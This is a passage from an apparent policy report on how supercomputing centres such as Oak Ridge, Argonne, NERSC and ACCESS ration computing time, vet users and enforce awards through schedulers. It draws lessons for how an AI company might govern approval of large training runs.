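| 100,000 | 65,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 195,000 | 200,000 |
| 600,000 | 390,000 | 350,000 |

The progressive cut lets the smallest project finish its work but takes another 40,000 node-hours from the largest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the science. A large project made up of many similar simulations can run fewer of them, but one enormous simulation may be worthless if the team gets only 58% of the node-hours it needs.

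Progressive cuts also give large groups another reason to split their requests. If the largest project in the example became three projects of 200,000 node-hours, each would receive its first 100,000 in full, leaving only enough time to grant 30% of the rest of each request. The three projects would get a total of 390,000 node-hours instead of 350,000, and the award to the project requesting 300,000 would fall from 200,000 to 160,000. Splitting gains nothing under a proportional cut. The incentive to split may be one reason ACCESS limits most PIs to a single Maximize request, even though every request at that level gets a full review.

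### Appeals

A PI has four weeks to appeal against a reduced award. Unlike INCITE, ACCESS lets a PI argue that the reviewers were wrong or unfair. The original reviewers consider the appeal where possible and should reply within two weeks. At least one reviewer has to support the appeal before the programme's allocations coordinator can decide on an increase.

An applicant whose request is rejected outright can't appeal and has to submit a revised version in the next round. After reconciliation, even a PI with a partial award may have to wait until the next meeting. Like INCITE, XSEDE usually had no time left for appeals, although a provider would occasionally offer a small supplement.

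### Canada's scaling by score and size

Canada's programme makes the quality of an application part of the calculation. Peer reviewers score each application out of five. For the 2026 round, 70% of the score depends on the research methods and the justification for the request, and 30% on the team's expertise and management. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada then scales requests for processor time by both their score and their size. In XSEDE's formula, a reviewer's rating had no direct effect on the cut, although a poor review could lower the amount the panel recommended.

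The table compares the 2024 round, as reported in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*, with the 2025 round, when new machines had greatly increased the supply of computing time. A core-year is the use of one processor core for a year. An RGU-year measures GPU time adjusted for the chip's speed, so a year on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 counts as 12.2 RGU-years.

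| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time available (core-years) | 232,560 | 700,192 |
| Processor time requested | 444,810 | 491,353 |
| Share of request awarded | 43% | 84% |
| GPU time available (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Share of request awarded | 21% | 31% |

Although the supply had roughly tripled, GPU time remained scarce, partly because demand from AI projects had grown. For GPUs, the Alliance also considers the technical justification and the group's past use, research area and size.

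A single application can distort the totals in a scheme like this. In 2020 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 15% of the GPU time that researchers requested, but the figure would have been 26% without one very large request. That implies one applicant asked for roughly 5,000 GPU-years, when the country had only 2,552 to allocate. If every request had been cut by the same proportion, this applicant would have received about 40% of all the GPU time awarded.

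One award from the 2026 round suggests that cuts to GPU requests can still be deep. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) reports that a project using AI to monitor dairy cows and poultry received 558 core-years and 10 RGU-years on the Narval machine. The Alliance doesn't accept GPU requests below 25 RGU-years per machine, so the group presumably got 40% or less of the GPU time it requested.

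Canada also sets a minimum score. In 2025, applications that scored below 2.1 received no processor time, even though the machines had more than enough for every request. The threshold was effectively the same in 2024, when demand was almost twice the supply, and the Alliance kept it for 2026. INCITE's cut-off moves with the number of applicants, so Canada's threshold is closer to the fixed standard that an AI company would need for approving training runs. But the score measures whether a project is feasible and will use the machine well, not whether it is safe. The threshold is also low, since the average application scored 3.9. Researchers who miss it can still run jobs at lower priority when the machines have room.

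## Checking who may use the machine

A supercomputer centre approves people separately from projects, so a project's members can't log in just because it has won time on the machine. The staff who open accounts check who each applicant is, where they work and whether US law lets them use the machine, but don't judge the research or the code. An excellent scientist on a top-ranked project can fail these checks. Anyone who passes also needs the PI's agreement to use a project's allocation.

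### What a project must pass at Oak Ridge

After a project wins time at Oak Ridge, its members can't apply for accounts until OLCF has set the project up. The PI must sign an agreement and go through the laboratory's personnel system, which can take 15 days or more. The PI's institution must also have an agreement with UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory for DOE. A university that refuses to sign can therefore stop a project that INCITE has already approved.

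The project also needs a review under export controls, the laws that restrict which technology and data people may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. The laboratory's export-control office examines the project request to see whether the team will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data. If so, OLCF's security team holds a call with the PI about how to protect it. The review leads to precautions for the data, not a decision on whether the work should go ahead.

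Some projects face stricter rules because they handle health records or military technology. OLCF checks the nationality of every user the PI wants to add to one of these projects. The team must also supply the network addresses of the devices it will use to reach the protected data, and the PI has to report any change in personnel.

Teams list their software when they apply. Renaud (2025) writes in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview* that if a member later wants to add a program that isn't listed, OLCF may need to review it first, and warns that AI tools may require careful review. This review is one of the few checks on what a team runs after it has won its award, but it depends partly on users asking for it, because they can install many programs themselves.

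### A new user's application

Suppose a German materials scientist at a US university joins an approved project. She fills in an account request form, and OLCF asks the PI for approval.

The laboratory also screens her for "cyber-only" access because she is a foreign national. Approval takes 15 to 35 days after she returns the form. Of her American colleagues, only the PI goes through this step. Her university needs a user agreement if it doesn't already have one, and she has to complete more paperwork if she will handle sensitive data.

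OLCF then sends her a token and the paperwork for identity proofing, in which she shows that she is the person named in the application. The token is a small device that displays a six-digit number that changes regularly. To log in to Frontier, she enters a PIN followed by the current number, so a thief would need both her PIN and her token. She can't use the same combination twice in a row. OLCF's less restricted "open" systems require only a password.

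If the PI's screening takes 15 days and the German scientist's then takes 35, she waits at least 50 days after the project's approval before she can log in.

The table shows who can stop the process at each step. OLCF doesn't publish its reasons for refusal at most steps, so the third column mostly lists likely reasons.

| Step | Who can stop it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| PI's agreement | The PI | The PI won't accept OLCF's terms |
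| Export-control review | The laboratory's export-control or security staff | The team can't protect sensitive data properly |
| Institutional agreement | The institution or UT-Battelle | They can't agree on terms |
| PI's consent to a new user | The PI | The applicant isn't part of the team |
| Personnel screening | The laboratory | OLCF gives no criteria |
| Nationality rule | OLCF | The applicant comes from a barred country |
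| Identity proofing | OLCF | The applicant can't prove who they are |

The nationality rule leaves no room for judgement. OLCF denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and nobody may use its computers to do work on behalf of nationals of those countries. This is a crude way to judge risk, because it excludes an Iranian dissident with harmless plans but has no effect on a dangerous applicant from Canada.

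Every party in this process has to agree, whereas on an INCITE review panel one person's objection goes into a shared rating and the others can outweigh it. To join a project, the German scientist needs the approval of both its PI and the personnel office. An AI company could copy this structure if it wanted any one approver to be able to stop a training run, although its approvers would have to ask very different questions.

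The German scientist doesn't have to start again if she joins a second project. Her existing token still works, and OLCF adds her to the new project's charge account once that project's PI agrees.

### Checks after the account opens

People change jobs, lose tokens and forget about old accounts, so OLCF repeats some of its checks. All users must reapply every year. OLCF disables an account if its owner hasn't used the centre's machines for six months, and the owner must then reapply. This makes sense because the owner of a forgotten account is unlikely to notice an intruder using it. Users must also tell OLCF promptly if they move to another institution, and immediately if they learn that someone has compromised an account.

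OLCF doesn't let people share an account, and disables one at once if it finds evidence that more than one person is using it. If people shared an account, the centre couldn't tell which of them had submitted a job. A company that required two people to approve a training run would need a similar rule, since one employee with access to a colleague's account could supply both approvals.

OLCF's own administrators are an exception, because those with full control of the systems can read all the data on them and log in as other users. The reliability of the account records therefore depends on how reliable these administrators are.

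OLCF can also withdraw access from anyone who poses a "security, safety, or operational risk", and can lock out a whole project if the PI is very late with a progress report.

Some identity checks are for reporting rather than security. Since 22 September 2025, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) has required all users to validate an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. According to ALCF's *ORCID Requirement Effective September 22*, DOE wants the identifiers for its annual statistics on users.

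### The ACCESS changes of September 2025

Checking users is harder for ACCESS than for Oak Ridge because its users work on machines at many centres. In September 2025, ACCESS tightened its rules for both principal investigators and ordinary users.

ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), published on 24 September, required everyone to register with an email address that matches their institution. A chemist at Purdue University, for example, must use a Purdue address rather than a Gmail one. Researchers who are retired, self-employed or otherwise unaffiliated can no longer use ACCESS machines, even as collaborators on someone else's project.

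A week later, ACCESS (2025) excluded anyone associated with certain foreign entities. It uses the government's list of state sponsors of terrorism and four others:

- the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions
- the companies covered by a 2021 executive order on investment in certain Chinese firms
- two lists that the Defense Department publishes under sections 1260H and 1286 of US defence laws.

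ACCESS enforces the email rule on whole projects as well as individuals. It told PIs that a project couldn't submit any request if any user's email address didn't match their organisation. For example, if one of a PI's ten users registered with a Yahoo address, the PI can't exchange credits for machine time, extend the project or add an eleventh user until that person's profile is corrected. The same restriction applied to the NAIRR pilot, a federal programme that gives researchers computing for AI, according to the minutes of ACCESS's executive council for 16 September (ACCESS, 2025).

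This gives the PI a strong reason to chase a colleague who ignores emails from ACCESS. But nine people who have followed the rules can also run out of machine time because one person hasn't. Some PIs will presumably remove that person, which solves the problem for the project but not for the user.

ACCESS said it made the changes because of an NSF notice of 10 July 2025, but the two are only loosely connected. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), as updated that November, covers research security training, foreign talent recruitment programmes, foreign funding of universities and Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded language and culture centres). It has no rule about email addresses or computer accounts. ACCESS's announcement also referred to NSF's guidance on who may submit a proposal, which may be a closer source for the ban on unaffiliated people.

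The rule on foreign entities came from NSF, which on 30 September told the operators of the machines it funds to exclude anyone associated with the Entity List, the executive order or the two Defense Department lists, "effective immediately". The council's minutes for that day, ACCESS's *2025-09-30* (2025), include the text of the instruction.

### What happened to researchers

By 30 September, ACCESS had removed eight users because their institutions were on the Entity List. Some less clear cases had to wait because the federal government shut down the next day. ACCESS's *2025-10-14* (2025) mentions a growing backlog of PIs and allocations for the programme to review with NSF staff when they returned.

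ACCESS didn't cancel existing allocations under the email rule, so a project that already had its machine time and needed nothing else could continue with a user who broke the rule. In March 2026, ACCESS staff counted about 1,300 people with Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses who had run jobs in the previous year. Some of those jobs were from before the rule, but blocking requests apparently hadn't made everyone update their profiles.

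At the same meeting, recorded in ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), the council discussed a much broader policy. NSF had earlier been concerned about particular countries, but it now wanted checks on all international users. Under the council's plan, a PI could no longer add an international collaborator directly. The PI would have to send ACCESS the person's name, email address, affiliation and ACCESS ID, with a reason for including them, and ACCESS staff would review the request. International users would also have to prove their eligibility again every year.

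More than 700 existing users were international, and ACCESS could have disabled their accounts immediately. One council member asked whether this would be good user support. Another replied that ACCESS didn't owe anyone access and only needed people to verify their details and follow the rules. The council approved the plan on condition that ACCESS also moved to remove users without institutional email addresses.

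The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which runs several large NSF-funded machines, had already made a similar change. From 6 January 2026, it deactivated accounts with generic email addresses until their owners logged in to an accounts page and corrected the address. TACC's representative told the ACCESS council that the centre had publicised the change for two weeks and received only about ten requests for help immediately afterwards. The low number suggests that most users could comply fairly easily. It is weaker evidence about retired or self-employed researchers, who had no institutional address to give and may not have bothered to ask for help.

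ACCESS doesn't appear to have published how many projects it blocked or how many researchers permanently lost access, so the harm to science is hard to judge. It also doesn't appear to have published a formal reply to complaints. In July 2026, ACCESS was aiming to launch the new system for international users by the end of the month (*2026-07-21*, 2026).

### Gaps in the checks

In March, the council was unusually frank about the limits of email addresses as proof of affiliation. Some international researchers have University of Illinois addresses that stay valid for a long time, so a person can leave the country and still appear to belong to a US university. Visiting researchers are also hard to classify. ACCESS might not learn that a user has moved until the next annual check. One council member doubted that the programme could defend such a system if a newspaper wrote about it.

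Another gap is that ACCESS doesn't control the machines. A resource provider can give someone an account without going through ACCESS, and ACCESS staff said they had no way to prevent this. Some providers report usage only after the jobs have run. TACC had started comparing user lists every night to find people who were on its machines but missing from ACCESS's records. This is a sensible safeguard, but it finds unauthorised users only after they are on the machines.

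Science gateways fall outside the rule on foreign entities. NSF's representatives didn't consider them a problem because gateway users have no direct access to the hardware. Someone who can't get an account might still be able to run some work through a gateway, although gateways usually offer a limited set of programs.

Many of these problems would be easier for an AI company, since it employs most of the people concerned and controls its own accounts. But it could still have a gap like the one between ACCESS and its providers if it approves users in one system and a cluster's administrators can add them in another. Somebody would then have to compare the two lists.

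### The PI's duty to supervise

Once a user has an account, the PI is responsible for much of the monitoring. ACCESS expects PIs to know what their collaborators are doing, how much computing time the project is using and where the work is heading. PIs must also make sure that every user they add is eligible and doesn't appear on a federal list. ACCESS requires the PI on a foreign researcher's project to have a substantive role in it, so they can't be PI in name only.

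OLCF likewise holds PIs and users "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their project produces data that the centre prohibits, such as classified information.

Relying on PIs makes sense because they know the science, usually know the people, and can lose their allocation if something goes wrong. A security officer looking at a fusion project's jobs would have trouble telling which ones were relevant. But most PIs have no training in investigating people or checking sanctions lists, and a busy professor may have dozens of users. The decision to stop letting PIs add international users suggests that ACCESS and NSF no longer consider PIs' checks sufficient on their own.

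PIs may also have trouble seeing what their collaborators are doing. On Frontier, each member's working directory is private by default, even from the PI. Under its policies, OLCF generally won't override a member's file permissions to let the PI in. Renaud's more recent guidance instead treats these files as the project's property and makes the PI's approval enough to change the permissions, though in either case the PI first needs a reason to look.

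### A vetted user with a different plan

Suppose the German scientist has now been on the project for six months. The project has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, the median INCITE award on that machine for 2026, and its approved work includes training AI models on materials data. She decides to use some of those node-hours to train a model that finds weaknesses in software, for a friend's company.

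None of the checks on her account would stop this. Her identity, employer and nationality are the same as before. The PI agreed to her joining the project and doesn't have to approve each job. She may not need new software, because the project already has the usual programs for training neural networks. The scheduler would accept the job because she is a valid user on a valid project with plenty of computing time left.

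She would be breaking OLCF's rules, which limit users to work within the scope of the approved project, and misuse can lead to criminal and civil penalties. But she can start the job without anyone else's help, and the PI might not notice it. A run on 256 nodes for ten hours would use 2,560 node-hours, less than 0.4% of the allocation. A run on 1,024 nodes for three days would use 73,728 node-hours, about 10.5%. The PI would be much more likely to ask about the larger run, but might believe her if she said it was a big materials model.

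The vetting would be more useful afterwards. Her token and individual account would make it hard for her to deny submitting the job, and OLCF reserves the right to monitor all activity and read any file without notice. The prospect of an investigation may deter most people. Acting afterwards also works reasonably well when the main harm is wasted computing time, since OLCF can close her account and the project loses only a few node-hours. If the model were dangerous and she had already copied it elsewhere, closing her account would do very little.

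The problem is worse if the PI is the one with the different plan. The PI chooses the team and is responsible for supervising it, so the other members might reasonably assume that any job the PI submits is part of the project. They may be students or junior colleagues whose careers depend on the PI. To catch this misuse before it happened, someone outside the team would have to compare the job with the work the committee approved.

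## How an award is enforced on the machine

Once a project has an award and its members have accounts, software makes almost all the remaining decisions. The scheduler determines whether and when each job runs and how much to deduct from the project's award. Staff would struggle to do this by hand. Allcock, Rich and colleagues report in *Experience and Practice of Batch Scheduling on Leadership Supercomputers at Argonne* that researchers submitted 283,385 jobs, about 200 a day, to Mira, an earlier Argonne supercomputer, between April 2013 and January 2017.

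### Charging jobs to a project

When a project starts, the centre records its award in an accounting system and attaches the approved users. At Argonne, the PI can then look up the project's usage by person, job and machine, according to ALCF's *sbank Allocation Accounting System*. On machines that run Slurm, the centre can block any new job unless a record links the user to the account being charged, according to Slurm's configuration manual. A researcher with a login then can't charge a job to a project she hasn't joined.

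The node-hours for each job come off the project's balance, so a 12-hour job on 1,024 Frontier nodes would reduce an award of 700,000 node-hours to 687,712. Some centres also vary the price. NERSC uses this formula:

charge = hours × nodes × priority factor × machine factor

NERSC charges 500 node-hours for a five-hour job on 100 CPU nodes at normal priority. Jobs that NERSC may interrupt get a discount after their first two hours. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado charges twice the normal rate for high-priority jobs, according to its *Job Priorities on Kestrel*.

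A project's balance is always slightly out of date. If a job starts on Tuesday and finishes on Wednesday, OLCF records it on Thursday. A 12-hour job on 5,645 Frontier nodes uses 67,740 node-hours, almost 10% of the median award for 2026, and none of that appears in the balance until the job is over. NERSC finalises each day's charges early the next morning and only then restricts projects whose balances have gone below zero. A project can therefore exceed its award by a large amount before the software restricts it.

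Argonne's system records refunds, but Oak Ridge doesn't give any. Oak Ridge can instead wait longer before lowering an overspent project's priority, which Renaud says has the same effect.

### What the scheduler checks

To submit a job at Argonne, a user states the project, the number of nodes, the maximum run time and the file systems the job will use. According to ALCF's *Running Jobs using PBS*, the centre's scheduler, PBS, returns an error if the project, run time or file systems are missing. Listing the file systems allows PBS to avoid starting a job when the storage it needs is down. PBS also rejects jobs that are too large, too small or too long for the queue. The project's balance then affects the job's priority or, for small discretionary projects, whether it can run.

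On Frontier, the maximum run time depends on the size of the job. The scheduler also treats the largest jobs as if they had already waited several days.

| Nodes requested | Maximum run time | Waiting time credited at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645 or more | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882 to 5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 184 to 1,881 | 12 hours | None |
| 92 to 183 | 6 hours | None |
| 1 to 91 | 2 hours | None |

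OLCF has a separate queue for jobs that use up to 64 nodes and run for up to 24 hours. In the main queue, each user can have only four jobs eligible to start at any time. Aurora allows jobs on 2,000 nodes or more to run for up to 24 hours, according to ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora*.

None of these checks covers what the job is for. The user doesn't have to state a purpose, can give the job any name, and can submit any program they have on the machine. So Frontier's scheduler would accept the German scientist's unapproved training run.

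OLCF and NERSC both ban production work from their "debug" queues, which let users test programs without a long wait, and NERSC may suspend the account of anyone who breaks the rule. This is the closest thing to a rule about the purpose of a single job, but it only separates tests from production runs and does not address whether a run serves the approved research.

The time limits also split a long training run into several jobs, which the scheduler treats like any other jobs from the same project. A three-day run on 1,024 Frontier nodes would need at least six 12-hour jobs. The team would save the model at the end of each job and load it at the start of the next, and could set Slurm to start each job only after the previous one had succeeded. A company that wanted several people to approve "a training run" would first have to work out which jobs belonged to the run.

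Enforcement would also have to cover changes made after approval. Users at both centres can edit a job while it waits in the queue. OLCF gives the example of a user who cuts a job from 2,000 nodes to 1,000 after realising that the data needs fewer. This is harmless when it only changes the charge, but if an approver had agreed to particular settings, somebody would need to check that the job still had them when it started.

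### Priority for large jobs

Large jobs need help from the scheduler because all their nodes have to be free at the same time. If the scheduler filled every gap with whatever job fitted, small jobs would keep taking nodes, and a job that needed half the machine might never start.

On Mira, Argonne dealt with this by adding to each waiting job's score every 15 seconds. The amount it added was:

(waiting time² ÷ requested time³) × (nodes requested ÷ nodes in the machine) × project weight

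Among jobs with equal waiting and requested times, one that needed half of Mira gained priority four times as fast as one that needed an eighth. Requesting 12 hours instead of six made the score grow one-eighth as fast, because the formula divided by the cube of the requested time. The project weight was normally one, but staff could raise it to favour a project or lower it to hold one back.

Argonne still gives larger jobs higher priority. It also considers whether the project has time left, which programme it belongs to and how long the job will take, according to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*. Most weeks begin with a "Big Run Day" on Aurora, when capability jobs submitted by Sunday evening get extra priority, unless their project has already used up its award. ALCF also raised the minimum job size for Aurora's large-job queues from 1,920 to 2,000 nodes on 19 June 2026, as announced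 in *Minimum Job Size of Aurora Large Queues to Increase June 19*.

The public centres can give large jobs priority because a committee has already decided that the project deserves time on the machine, and because DOE paid for the machines to run large jobs. An AI company worried about dangerous training runs would probably want to make its largest jobs wait for more checks.

### When the award runs out

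A centre can impose a hard or soft limit on a project that has used its whole award. Under a hard limit, the scheduler refuses new jobs or holds them indefinitely. A soft limit lets the project keep running jobs on worse terms, such as a longer wait. Schedulers support both approaches. SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, part of Slurm's official documentation, describes some limits that make new jobs wait and others that cause the scheduler to reject them.

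Oak Ridge uses a soft limit. If a project has used between 100% and 125% of its award, the facility treats its jobs as if they had been submitted 30 days later than they were. Above 125%, the penalty rises to 365 days. Overspent projects also get shorter maximum run times, and at 125% they can have only three jobs running at once.

These penalties are large compared with the credit for job size. A job on 6,000 nodes normally gets eight days of credit. If its project has used 110% of its award, the job ends up 22 days behind a one-node job submitted at the same moment by a project with time remaining. Beyond 125%, it would be 357 days behind. In practice, a job with a penalty like that runs only when there are free nodes that no job ahead of it can use.

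Argonne's rules depend on the type of project. Once a small discretionary project has a negative balance, it can't run jobs until it has asked for more time. Argonne's *Managing Your Allocations* tells these projects to explain what they achieved with the original award and what they will do with the extra hours.

Argonne treats INCITE and ALCC projects much more leniently. In the first 11 months of the allocation year, they can "overburn", or keep running capability jobs in the regular queues until they have used 125% of their award. After that, their jobs go to low-priority "backfill" queues. Smaller jobs go to backfill as soon as the award runs out, and in the final month capability jobs do too.

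The overburn rule was once more generous but applied for a shorter time. On Mira, it let projects use up to 200% of their award during the third quarter of the year. Argonne turned overburn off in the fourth quarter so that projects that had started late didn't have to compete with those that had already used up their allocations.

Some centres start lowering a project's job priority before its award runs out. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, a project's jobs get higher priority when it has used a smaller share of its allocation, according to NCSA's *Prioritization, Reservations, and Node Sharing*. This part of the priority calculation doesn't cause a sudden drop in priority when a project reaches 100% of its allocation.

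### The Argonne rule for an average project

The average 2026 INCITE project on Aurora received 871,000 node-hours, according to Berrill and colleagues. (Dividing the programme's 29.3 million node-hours on Aurora by its 37 projects gives 792,000. The slides don't explain the difference, but the rule works the same way with either figure.) With an extra 25%, or 217,750 node-hours, the project can run capability jobs in the regular queues until its total reaches 1,088,750. The extra time equals about 20 hours on all of Aurora.

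The 2026 INCITE awards follow the calendar year, which gives the following rules for production jobs:

| Node-hours already used | Capability jobs, January to November | Capability jobs, December | Smaller jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 871,000 | Regular queues | Regular queues | Regular queues |
| 871,000 to 1,088,750 | Regular queues | Backfill | Backfill |
| More than 1,088,750 | Backfill | Backfill | Backfill |

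Suppose the team uses the last of its award at the end of August and then wants to run a series of 12-hour simulations, each on 2,500 nodes, which is well above 20% of the machine. Each simulation uses 30,000 node-hours. After seven of them, the project has used 1,081,000 node-hours, just below the 125% limit. The eighth would presumably also go to a regular queue, since the project is still under the limit when the job starts, and would bring the total to 1,111,000. The ninth would go to backfill.

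If the same team wanted to analyse its results on 1,000 nodes in September, that job would go to backfill immediately, although it would be much smaller than the simulations and use less compute. If the team had instead used up its award at the end of November, it would get no overburn in the regular queues. ALCF tells projects that they are most likely to benefit from overburn if they use up their awards early.

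### Restricting access at NERSC and in Ohio

NERSC still lets members run some jobs after their project runs out of time. Those with no other active project can log in, but they can submit jobs only to a queue called "overrun", which is free and has the lowest priority on the machine. Higher-priority work can interrupt an overrun job once it has run for two hours. Members of a second project with time left can keep working as long as they charge their jobs to that project.

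The PI can also give each member of a project a quota. A member who uses all of it faces the same restriction, even if the project has plenty left. The PI or a project manager can raise the quota. This stops one student from accidentally using up a group's entire award. It is also one of the few cases where a named person has to act before a particular colleague can continue.

The Ohio Supercomputer Center links access to the next round of review. Its rules are in an undated document titled *Negative Balance Policy Proposal*, so the centre may not have adopted them in exactly this form. They apply to most academic projects, but not to classes or companies. The centre uses a project's average consumption over 60 days to predict when its balance will run out, and warns the PI 45, 30 and 15 days before. When the balance falls below zero, the centre blocks new jobs, but jobs already running or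 in the queue can still push the project further into debt.

The project can start running jobs again once its application for more time is under review. The centre blocks it a second time if its debt reaches half of its previous award or half of the new request, whichever is smaller. The project then has to wait for the allocations committee to award more time. The centre deducts the debt from any new award.

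Suppose a project's last award was 100,000 units and it now requests 60,000. While the committee considers the request, the project can go up to 30,000 units into debt. If it uses all 30,000 and then receives the full 60,000, it has 30,000 left. If the committee awards only 20,000, the project is still 10,000 units in debt.

The centre wanted research to continue during a review that can take a long time. It also wanted to keep PIs at universities that charge for computing from running up bills they couldn't pay. The compromise seems sensible for both purposes, but it allows work to restart as soon as an application is submitted, and a weak application earns the same temporary credit as a strong one. An AI company couldn't use this rule for safety approvals, because a team could finish a dangerous training run before the reviewers reached a decision.

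### Why centres use soft limits

Soft limits exist mainly because an idle supercomputer wastes a lot of money. Berrill and colleagues tell INCITE applicants that an average award is worth several million dollars. If 5% of Frontier stood idle for a year, researchers would lose about 4 million node-hours, or nearly six median awards. OLCF's soft limit gives priority to projects with time left but keeps the machine busy if there is other work to do.

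Centres also report how busy their machines are. ALCF (2025) reports 94.7% utilisation in 2024 for Polaris, Argonne's smaller machine. Many centres treat utilisation as their most important measure, according to Allcock and colleagues, but Argonne accepts lower utilisation to run capability jobs. When a very large job is next in line, the scheduler has to keep nodes empty until enough are free. Short jobs from overspent projects can fill some of those gaps with little effect on anyone else. Utilisation at Argonne rose from about 70% in 2008 to about 90% as its scheduling improved and its users learned to work with the system.

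This argument works well for backfill queues, but not for Argonne's overburn in the regular queues. There, an overspent project's capability jobs can compete with capability jobs from projects that still have time left, although ALCF reserves the right to put the projects with time left first. Argonne allows overburn for two other reasons. Overburn encourages capability work, and the centre agrees with its funders each year on a minimum share of that work. It also rewards teams for running early, since Argonne had found that many were hoarding their time until late in the year.

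A soft limit is a reasonable way to ration computing time, because overuse mainly makes other people wait longer, but it would be a poor way to enforce a safety decision. Suppose a company approved a training run of 871,000 node-hours because its experts thought a model trained with that much computing would be safe. A scheduler with Oak Ridge's rules would let the team continue past that figure whenever the cluster had free nodes, and the only penalty would be a delay. The company would need a hard limit for that run, even if it left some chips idle.

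### Penalties for late reports

Public centres do suspend access when a principal investigator fails to meet a requirement. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) requires a quarterly progress report because it has to track how projects use its machines. If the report is a month late, OLCF suspends new job submissions for the project. After three months, it suspends the logins of everyone on the project, on all its systems.

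The penalties for late reports are much tougher than those for exceeding an award. A project that has used 130% of its award can keep running jobs at low priority, but a project with half its award left can't submit any if the PI is a month late with a report. As written, the penalty at three months covers every system, so a postdoc on two Oak Ridge projects could lose access to both because one PI is three months late with a report.

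The difference makes some sense, because a PI can fix a late report in an afternoon, and the threat of the whole team losing access is a strong reason to do it, whereas a team that has used up its award can't give the node-hours back. The penalty also shows that Oak Ridge can stop a project completely. But the penalty only guarantees that a report arrives, because OLCF's reporting policy sets no penalty for a report that is vague or leaves out part of what the team did.

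### One approval for many jobs

An award authorises a project's total use in advance, and pullback changes only that total. Staff seldom examine individual jobs. One approval for 871,000 node-hours on Aurora could cover 29 jobs that each use 2,500 nodes for 12 hours, or about 3,400 jobs that each use 256 nodes for an hour. The centre's rules affect when those jobs run and eventually slow or stop them.

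Staff review particular work when a team wants more than the rules allow. At Oak Ridge, a council meets weekly to consider requests such as longer run times. At Argonne, an INCITE or ALCC project that wants additional overburn hours has to describe its plans, goals and timetable, and the scheduling committee, the allocations committee and ALCF's managers all review the request. This is closer to what an AI company would need, because several groups consider specific work before it is done. But they don't review jobs that stay within the normal limits, even those with an unusual purpose.

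Existing software could support narrower approvals. Slurm lets administrators hold an individual job, so a centre could in principle keep a job waiting until the right people had approved it. Argonne's accounting system also lets a PI divide an award into "suballocations", each with its own list of users, number of hours, and start and end dates. A PI could give one researcher 75,000 node-hours for two weeks in March, which is close to approving a single training run. By default, though, every member of the project can use the whole award. The PI can also create a suballocation without anyone else's approval, and the researcher who receives it can still use the time to run a program other than the one it was meant for.

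## Delay, reviewer workload and faster routes

Researchers who need a supercomputer may have to wait for the next call for proposals, for a decision, for accounts and agreements to be set up, and then for each job to reach the front of the queue. Reviewers judge the work only during the second wait, so a programme can shorten the others without weakening its review.

### The INCITE calendar

New proposals for INCITE's 2027 awards were due on 15 June 2026. Berrill and colleagues gave early November as the target for decisions and 1 February 2027 as the start date. On that schedule, successful applicants wait about seven and a half months from the deadline to the first day of access, about a month longer than in the previous round, when awards began in January.

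| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 11 April to 16 June in the 2025 call | 66 days |
| Review and selection | 15 June to early November 2026 | About 20 weeks |
| Agreements, accounts and set-up | Early November 2026 to 1 February 2027 | About 13 weeks |
| Job queue | From 1 February 2027 | Varies with each job |

The dates for the 2025 call come from ALCF.

INCITE urges winners to start on their agreements as soon as possible in the 13 weeks between decision and access. Personnel screening at Oak Ridge can take several weeks, but if a team applies for accounts promptly, most of the vetting should fit into this period without adding to the delay. Someone who joins the project in March, after access has begun, has to wait for all of the vetting.

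The wait for a call can be longer than all of this. If a team realises on 16 June 2026 that it needs Frontier, and INCITE keeps the same calendar, the team would apply in June 2027 and start in February 2028, more than 19 months later. A team whose need arises at a random point in the year would wait an average of six months for the deadline and about 13 and a half months in total.

Teams with longer awards face this less often. INCITE projects can last three years, subject to the annual review. ALCC, the programme in which DOE officials choose the projects, now also accepts requests for up to three years, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Teams with multi-year ALCC awards must still submit a renewal proposal for each later year.

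ALCC had issued its most recent call by November 2025, for awards starting in July 2026. If the next call follows the same pattern, a team that INCITE turns down in November can apply to ALCC almost immediately.

Queue waits, by contrast, recur with every job. A three-day training run on Frontier needs at least six 12-hour jobs. If each job joined the queue after the previous one finished and then waited two days, the run would take 15 days instead of three. The two-day wait is only illustrative, since actual waits depend on the size of the job and what else is in the queue. INCITE's 2027 application form includes a new question about whether teams that can't tolerate such waits need services such as on-demand or near-real-time computing.

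### Calendars at ACCESS and NERSC

ACCESS accepts applications for its three smaller project types at any time. Only the largest requests, called Maximize, wait for a panel that meets twice a year. The next Maximize deadline is 31 January 2027, and awards start on 1 April. That 60-day wait is about a quarter as long as INCITE's.

The next table compares these calendars with XSEDE's. Its last column assumes that a researcher's need arises at a random time and that deadlines are evenly spaced. The XSEDE figures use the application window that closed on 15 October, which ACCESS (2022) announced for projects expiring at the end of that year.

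| Programme | Deadlines each year | Deadline to start | Average wait, including the wait for a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE, 2027 awards | 1 | 231 days | 13.5 months |
| ACCESS Maximize, April 2027 awards | 2 | 60 days | 5 months |
| XSEDE large requests, January 2023 awards | 4 | 78 days | 4 months |

NERSC, the DOE centre at Berkeley, accepts new projects for most of its allocation year. For the 2025 year, which ran until 21 January 2026, it stopped on 1 November. A researcher with a new idea in early November therefore had to wait almost 12 weeks for the next year to begin. NERSC sent out the 2026 awards in the week of 15 December, about five weeks before they took effect.

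According to NERSC, its own staff evaluate exploratory and educational projects and requests for the director's reserve, rather than sending them to DOE. These projects draw on the centre's pools of time, so they don't compete with the mission-science proposals that DOE managers consider.

### How much work the reviewers do

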